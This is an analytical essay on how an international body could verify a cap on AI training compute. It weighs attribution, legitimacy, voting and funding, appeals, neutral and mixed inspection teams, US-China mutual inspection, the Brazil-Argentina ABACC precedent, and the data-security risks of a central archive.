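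An AI verification body should therefore report who controlled the chips and who authorised the run, where it has evidence, and say how confident it is. The member states should decide whether the government broke the treaty and what penalty follows. Attribution will be harder for secret sites and for computing time rented through front companies. A separate team could handle those cases, so that the inspectors who need to return to the country are not the ones accusing it.

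The treaty should give the verification body the power to determine who is responsible for a violation from the start. Russia could call the OPCW's attribution team illegitimate partly because other members had created it by majority vote during the Syrian war, when everyone knew which government it was likely to blame.

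## Legitimacy: who should govern the inspectors, and whether one central body is needed

Russia's objection to how the OPCW created its attribution team would apply even if every finding about Douma were correct, because it concerns legitimacy. A verification body is legitimate when the states it inspects, and those that rely on its reports, accept its right to inspect and to report what it found.

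Pressure can make states accept an inspection body that doesn't deserve their acceptance. UNSCOM had clear legal authority from the Security Council, but Iraq submitted to it only under the terms of a ceasefire. Under Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency, only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips, so most governments would have to cooperate whatever they thought of the rules. The agency could grow out of a network of safety institutes that in 2024 included the United States and ten partners, but not China. If China submitted, it would be obeying rules its rivals had written, and it would probably stop once it could make enough chips of its own.

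A body's authority is more legitimate if the states under it consented to its rules and can get its mistakes corrected. The IAEA does fairly well on consent. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the agency's legitimacy as adequate because it rests on treaties that nearly every state has joined. It also warns that uneven enforcement makes the agency look less neutral, and that its legitimacy weakens whenever its results enter a political process that great powers dominate.

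States also accept inspectors more readily if they get something in return. The IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy and the OPCW with peaceful chemistry, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe AI applications. That would matter most to countries with no large data centres, whose main reason to join would otherwise be access to reports on other countries' data centres.

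### Votes, money and who gets inspected

A state accused of a breach can block the finding under a consensus rule, while under majority rule its enemies can outvote it. One compromise is a double majority, which requires a majority of the states that host large data centres and a majority of those that don't. Suppose a body has 30 members, six of which are hosts, and the accused state may not vote. A finding against a host would need the votes of three of the other five hosts and 13 of the 24 remaining members, so neither a group of allied hosts nor the states without large data centres could condemn a host alone.

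Voting rules also affect which states join. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) recommends the approach that produced the ban on cluster munitions. From 2007, a group of governments agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline and allowed votes, so no single state could block the treaty. The ban has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons. The approach suits a treaty that works by shaming violators, but a compute cap without the United States and China would miss most of the computers it was meant to limit.

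The body could fund itself by charging members according to the number of chips they declare, since chips determine how much work the inspectors have. But a country with 60 per cent of the chips would pay 60 per cent of the budget, and could cripple the body by leaving. It would also have a small extra reason to under-declare. Capping any one country's share at, say, 20 per cent would limit the damage, but countries with nothing to inspect would have to make up the difference.

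The choice of whom to inspect has probably harmed nuclear inspection more than voting or funding has. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors but exempts the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. India refused to sign the treaty, which it called discriminatory, and built nuclear weapons.

A high compute cap could reverse that imbalance by putting most of the inspections in the countries with the biggest data centres, whereas a low one would spread them everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. That would include many universities. Running at 40 per cent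 of full speed, 16 of these chips would take about 5,000 years to reach the cap of 10²⁷ operations set for the data centre in the running example. The draft sets its limits so low because the researchers believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and because better software keeps reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

### Rights to object in 128 agreements

An inspected state will also want a way to contest a finding. Suppose the inspectors report that a training run used 1.10 × 10²⁷ operations, assuming the chips averaged 40 per cent of full speed, but the company says they averaged 36 per cent. By the company's figure, the run used 0.99 × 10²⁷ operations, just under the cap. Someone other than the team that chose the 40 per cent figure should decide who is right.

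Past treaties have been weak on recourse, the ability to challenge a finding, according to a team's analysis from a 2026 research hackathon. The team used the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University, which covers 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. They coded each agreement for recourse, access (the authority to see and inspect) and burden (the weight of reporting and compliance). Access and burden rose almost together across the agreements, but recourse did not keep pace with either.

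The team also found that inspection rights and heavy obligations were concentrated in two-party agreements, while agreements among many parties gave members more opportunities for consultation but weaker powers to inspect. If an AI body followed that pattern, most of its members could file complaints, while a few governments with large amounts of compute would inspect and decide what counted as compliance.

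The result is plausible, partly because access and burden almost have to go together. Inspectors need declarations to check, but treaty drafters don't have to include an appeal. The result is still early, though, because teams at the hackathon had 48 hours to write four to eight pages.

The coding also records whether a mechanism exists but not whom it applies to, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks mild by this measure. The team therefore added two questions that it could not answer from the data: whether a regime rests on consent or coercion, and whether a state can leave without losing everything.

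Agreements with no inspectors also distort the comparison. Wan and colleagues, who used the same database, found that nearly 40 per cent of the agreements have no oversight. These agreements score low on access and probably on burden, which makes the two appear correlated even if they are unrelated among treaties with inspectors. A better test would leave these agreements out.

A workable right to object might give the company ten days to demand that people outside the original team measure the disputed run again. A panel of three would then rule. Each side would choose one member, and those two would choose the third. The chips should stop training in the meantime, because otherwise a state could file objections just to finish the run.

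### Countries with no laboratory to favour

States might more readily accept inspectors from countries with little at stake. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) proposes Australia as a leader in AI verification. A country with frontier laboratories could treat them leniently, or use an inspection to study a rival's methods. Australia's models are far behind the frontier, so it has no leading laboratory to protect and no advanced programme that stolen secrets could improve.

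Australia also has experience with the nuclear test ban. In 1996, when the consensus rule let a single state block the treaty, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly. It hosts 21 facilities of the test-ban monitoring network, the third most of any country.

The obvious objection is Australia's alliance with the United States, and the Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust Australia equally. A country without laboratories can still pass secrets to an ally that has them. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations. The work provides useful experience, but Chinese officials could reasonably question how freely the institute would report a breach by a company whose cooperation it needs.

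UNSCOM's record suggests that a leader's nationality offers limited protection. Its first leader came from Sweden, which then belonged to no military alliance, and its second came from Australia, but UNSCOM depended on American technology under both.

The United States and China could choose the neutral countries themselves. Suppose 12 countries without frontier laboratories offer inspectors, and the two rivals may each strike out four. Between four and eight countries would remain, and neither government could say that those had been forced on it. But the remaining countries might have few people who can read a training log, since specialists tend to work where the laboratories are.

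Neutral states may be more useful at first as builders and testers of equipment. The Lowy Institute wants the Australian government to fund research on verification and to let researchers try power monitoring in working data centres. Australia has 160 data centres and another 90 in development. Its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years and no explicit mandate for verification, so the research and trials would need new money.

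### Teams drawn from both sides

Rival states could also staff the inspections together and watch each other. Under the superintelligence draft, inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be present at the site and approve in writing each training run above 10²² operations in any member country. For a surprise inspection, both the inspected state and the requesting state would have to approve the team.

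A mixed team makes a false report harder, because both sides would have to agree to it, but it doesn't protect confidentiality. If American and Chinese inspectors visit an Indian data centre together, two foreign governments may learn its secrets instead of one. Mixed teams are therefore best suited to tasks where the inspectors see very little, such as reading a pass or fail from a sealed device.

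They also need a rule for settling disagreements. If both inspectors must sign a finding, an American inspector may refuse to sign one against an American company, and a Chinese inspector may do the same for a Chinese company. If either signature is enough, each government can accuse the other at will. A third inspector from a country both accept could break the tie, but would decide every contested case and come under pressure from both governments.

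### Four designs, by who holds the data

| Design | Who holds the inspection data | Who judges compliance | What other countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central inspectorate | The body | Its member states | The body's reports |
| Mutual inspection | The United States and China, each about the other | Each of the two | Whatever the two publish |
| Joint regional agency, as in Brazil and Argentina | The agency, with the IAEA also inspecting | The two neighbours and the IAEA | The IAEA's reports |
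| Hybrid, as in the superintelligence draft | A technical body, with everything passed to the United States and China | Those two, by consensus | What the two, or their technical body, decide to share |

The September 2026 call for an international institution points towards the first design, but the United States and China have so far dealt with each other directly.

### The United States and China checking each other

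When two states have agreed to inspections, they have nearly always inspected each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements. In agreements with more members, they did so in 53 per cent of mechanisms, and an international body carried out the rest.

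International bodies account for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms in the data, but they carry out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, in which one state formally challenges another's compliance. Their inspectors also tend to get access to whole areas, whereas states inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most in hostile cases. They recommend bilateral oversight of laboratories in the near term, while governments lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

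That inference goes slightly beyond the data. Thirteen is a small sample, and mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent. The study counts what the treaties provide for, so it cannot show whether the international bodies did the job better. It was also produced at a two-day online event in April 2026, where more than 20 teams worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre's datasets, according to the centre's *AMC Data*.

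Talks between the US and China are at an early stage. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that negotiators discussed incident notifications in September 2026. These notifications need no inspectors. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Asia Society expects disputes over intent, access and verification to complicate even discussions of AI safety, because the two countries are also competing over chips, talent and military uses.

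In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of researchers from both countries, examine how to turn a broad goal into a claim that someone can check. They discuss three approaches to checking it, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary, and consider how the two countries could develop the instruments in a way both trust. They do not present any of this as ready. The methods differ in maturity, and regulators and companies would have to test them.

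Joint development might be the easiest part to start. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification methods as one of the more suitable areas for such cooperation. If engineers from both sides design a power probe together, neither government has to take the other's word for what is inside it.

Proof-based methods, which check a computation without exposing its data, would suit a two-party agreement especially well. An article in Lawfare argues that they would let the United States and China verify each other's compliance while keeping their secrets. Neither government would have to hold the other's files, but undeclared data centres would still escape verification.

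Two-party agreements also end easily. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. No other institution had the job of continuing its inspections.

### Brazil and Argentina's joint agency

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) falls between mutual inspection and an international body. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, founded it on 18 July 1991. A participant in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* recalls that the original idea was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other. The two countries exchanged lists of nuclear facilities and material in January 1991 and began a kind of improvised inspection before signing the agreement that created ABACC.

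The agency kept the crossed arrangement, in which Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. ABACC says this keeps the results impartial. Before each trip, the inspectors collect equipment and metal seals from the agency and learn about the site. The operator accompanies them throughout the visit. Afterwards they return the equipment, write a report and enter their measurements in ABACC's database. The data therefore belongs to a joint institution, although every inspector comes from one of the two countries.

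ABACC has lasted, and it lists 98 inspectors for 2025. IPS reported that in 2009 Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentina and Argentines made 60 to Brazil. An Argentine official at the agency told IPS that the model could help in the Middle East, in Korea, or between India and Pakistan, but none of them has copied it. Dunlap's *ABACC to the future* describes it as still the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards body. VeSPoTec's *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification* notes that some experts doubt the institution could work elsewhere, even if other regions could use its techniques.

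A joint inspection agency was easier for Brazil and Argentina than it would be for the United States and China. Relations between the two had been improving since the mid-1980s, so the agency consolidated an existing reconciliation. Both had similar things to hide, including uranium enrichment plants (Argentina now has two under safeguards and Brazil has three), and they were not racing each other. The IAEA also inspects both countries, so other states do not have to rely on two neighbours vouching for each other.

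Outside oversight is the feature most worth copying. An American-Chinese agency could employ inspectors from both countries and keep their measurements in a joint database, but other governments would want a body like the IAEA to check its work.

### The hybrid in the superintelligence draft

The superintelligence draft assumes the opposite, that the two leading powers will believe only their own analysis. It would create a technical body with a division to consolidate declarations and intelligence from governments and confidential reports from whistleblowers. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort alongside this body, which would have to pass both of them everything it received or produced, unfiltered.

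Other articles, however, require the division to protect commercial and state secrets and inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. Members must hand over saved copies of models from monitored training runs when the technical body asks. One article denies members access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but another forbids the body to withhold anything from Washington and Beijing. The draft does not settle which article would prevail for the weights of a French or Indian model.

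The treaty's voting rules give smaller members very little power. An executive council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, appoints the director-general, sets and funds the budget, and can amend the treaty for all members. Other members may recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them.

A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the dispute, the council decides by consensus, so either of the two powers could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own territory. A third country has no such protection. If it left the treaty, it would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its larger chip clusters, and it could still face sabotage or military strikes if others had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

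The draft defends the arrangement as realistic, on the grounds that no agreement would work without the two countries where most frontier development happens and that a small council can act quickly. It acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information, and considers that risk worth taking to avoid extinction. Someone who shares its estimate of the danger might agree. For an ordinary compute cap, the risk looks too high, because the design has the main weakness of a central store, one institution with files on everybody, and also gives copies to the two governments most able to exploit them.

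A narrower clause would remove much of the difficulty. It could give the United States and China the data about each other, since neither will sign without it. The technical body would keep other members' files and release only its verdicts.

### The argument against a central store

The case for doing without a central body's files can be set out in five premises.

1. Checking a compute cap requires sensitive data about each large site.
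2. A central body would collect that data from every country and keep it together.
3. A collection of this kind is more valuable to a thief than any single file, and more people can reach it.
4. The United States and China have the largest sites and will check each other with their own inspectors and satellites anyway.
5. Those checks give each of them enough assurance to keep to the cap.

If all five hold, the central store adds danger without making the cap any safer, and the two powers should simply inspect each other.

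The first premise is true today but may become less true as pass-or-fail instruments improve. The third is hard to dispute. Iran's alleged possession of confidential IAEA documents and the Russian officers outside the OPCW show how attractive such an archive can be.

The second premise is weaker, because a body can have authority over data it does not store. Its inspectors could examine logs at the data centre and leave them there. The argument therefore applies to a central archive but not to a central inspectorate.

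The fourth describes two countries and stops working as more join, because mutual inspection exposes less than a central body only while the group is very small. Two states inspecting each other would each hold one foreign file. If ten states did the same, each would hold nine, making 90 files in ten capitals, whereas a central body would hold ten files in one building.

The fifth leaves out everyone else.

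### Taking the great powers' word

Countries such as Kenya and Indonesia have a stake in whether the cap holds, since a dangerous model would not stay in the country that trained it. If the United States and China inspected only each other, other countries would learn only what those two chose to announce. The two might keep quiet about a breach to protect a trade deal, both exceed the cap and overlook each other's violations, or accuse a third country on evidence nobody else could examine.

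Smaller states would lose the kind of help the IAEA gave them in 2003, when it showed that the Niger uranium papers were forged. That gave governments an independent assessment of the papers while they were deciding whether to support the invasion of Iraq.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference between mutual inspection and a central body. Suppose a small state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the two powers is cheating. Mutual inspection would catch 80 per cent of breaches, but the two governments would settle half of those privately, so the world would hear of 40 per cent. If the governments announce that all is well, the small state should still put the chance of a breach at about 13 per cent. The same announcement from a central body that was equally good at detection, and reported nine in ten of the breaches it found, would lower the figure to about 7 per cent.

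Settling a concern privately is still sometimes useful, so it would be reasonable to let the two powers keep it to themselves for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and then require them to disclose it.

Smaller states can get most of this assurance without an archive. When the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, a few witnesses from countries that both accept could go with them. The operator would give the central body a hash of its log and keep the log on site. The body would publish the verdict and the witnesses' names. If anyone disputed the verdict, a panel could return to the site, open the log and use the hash to check that nobody had changed it. The body would hold almost nothing worth stealing. However, its members would still have to trust the witnesses, and undeclared sites would need a separate search.

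The United States and China could begin with one or two sites each, much as Brazil and Argentina started inspecting before they had an agency. But once their arrangement was working, they would have less reason to let outside witnesses in, so the first agreement should set a date for the witnesses to arrive.
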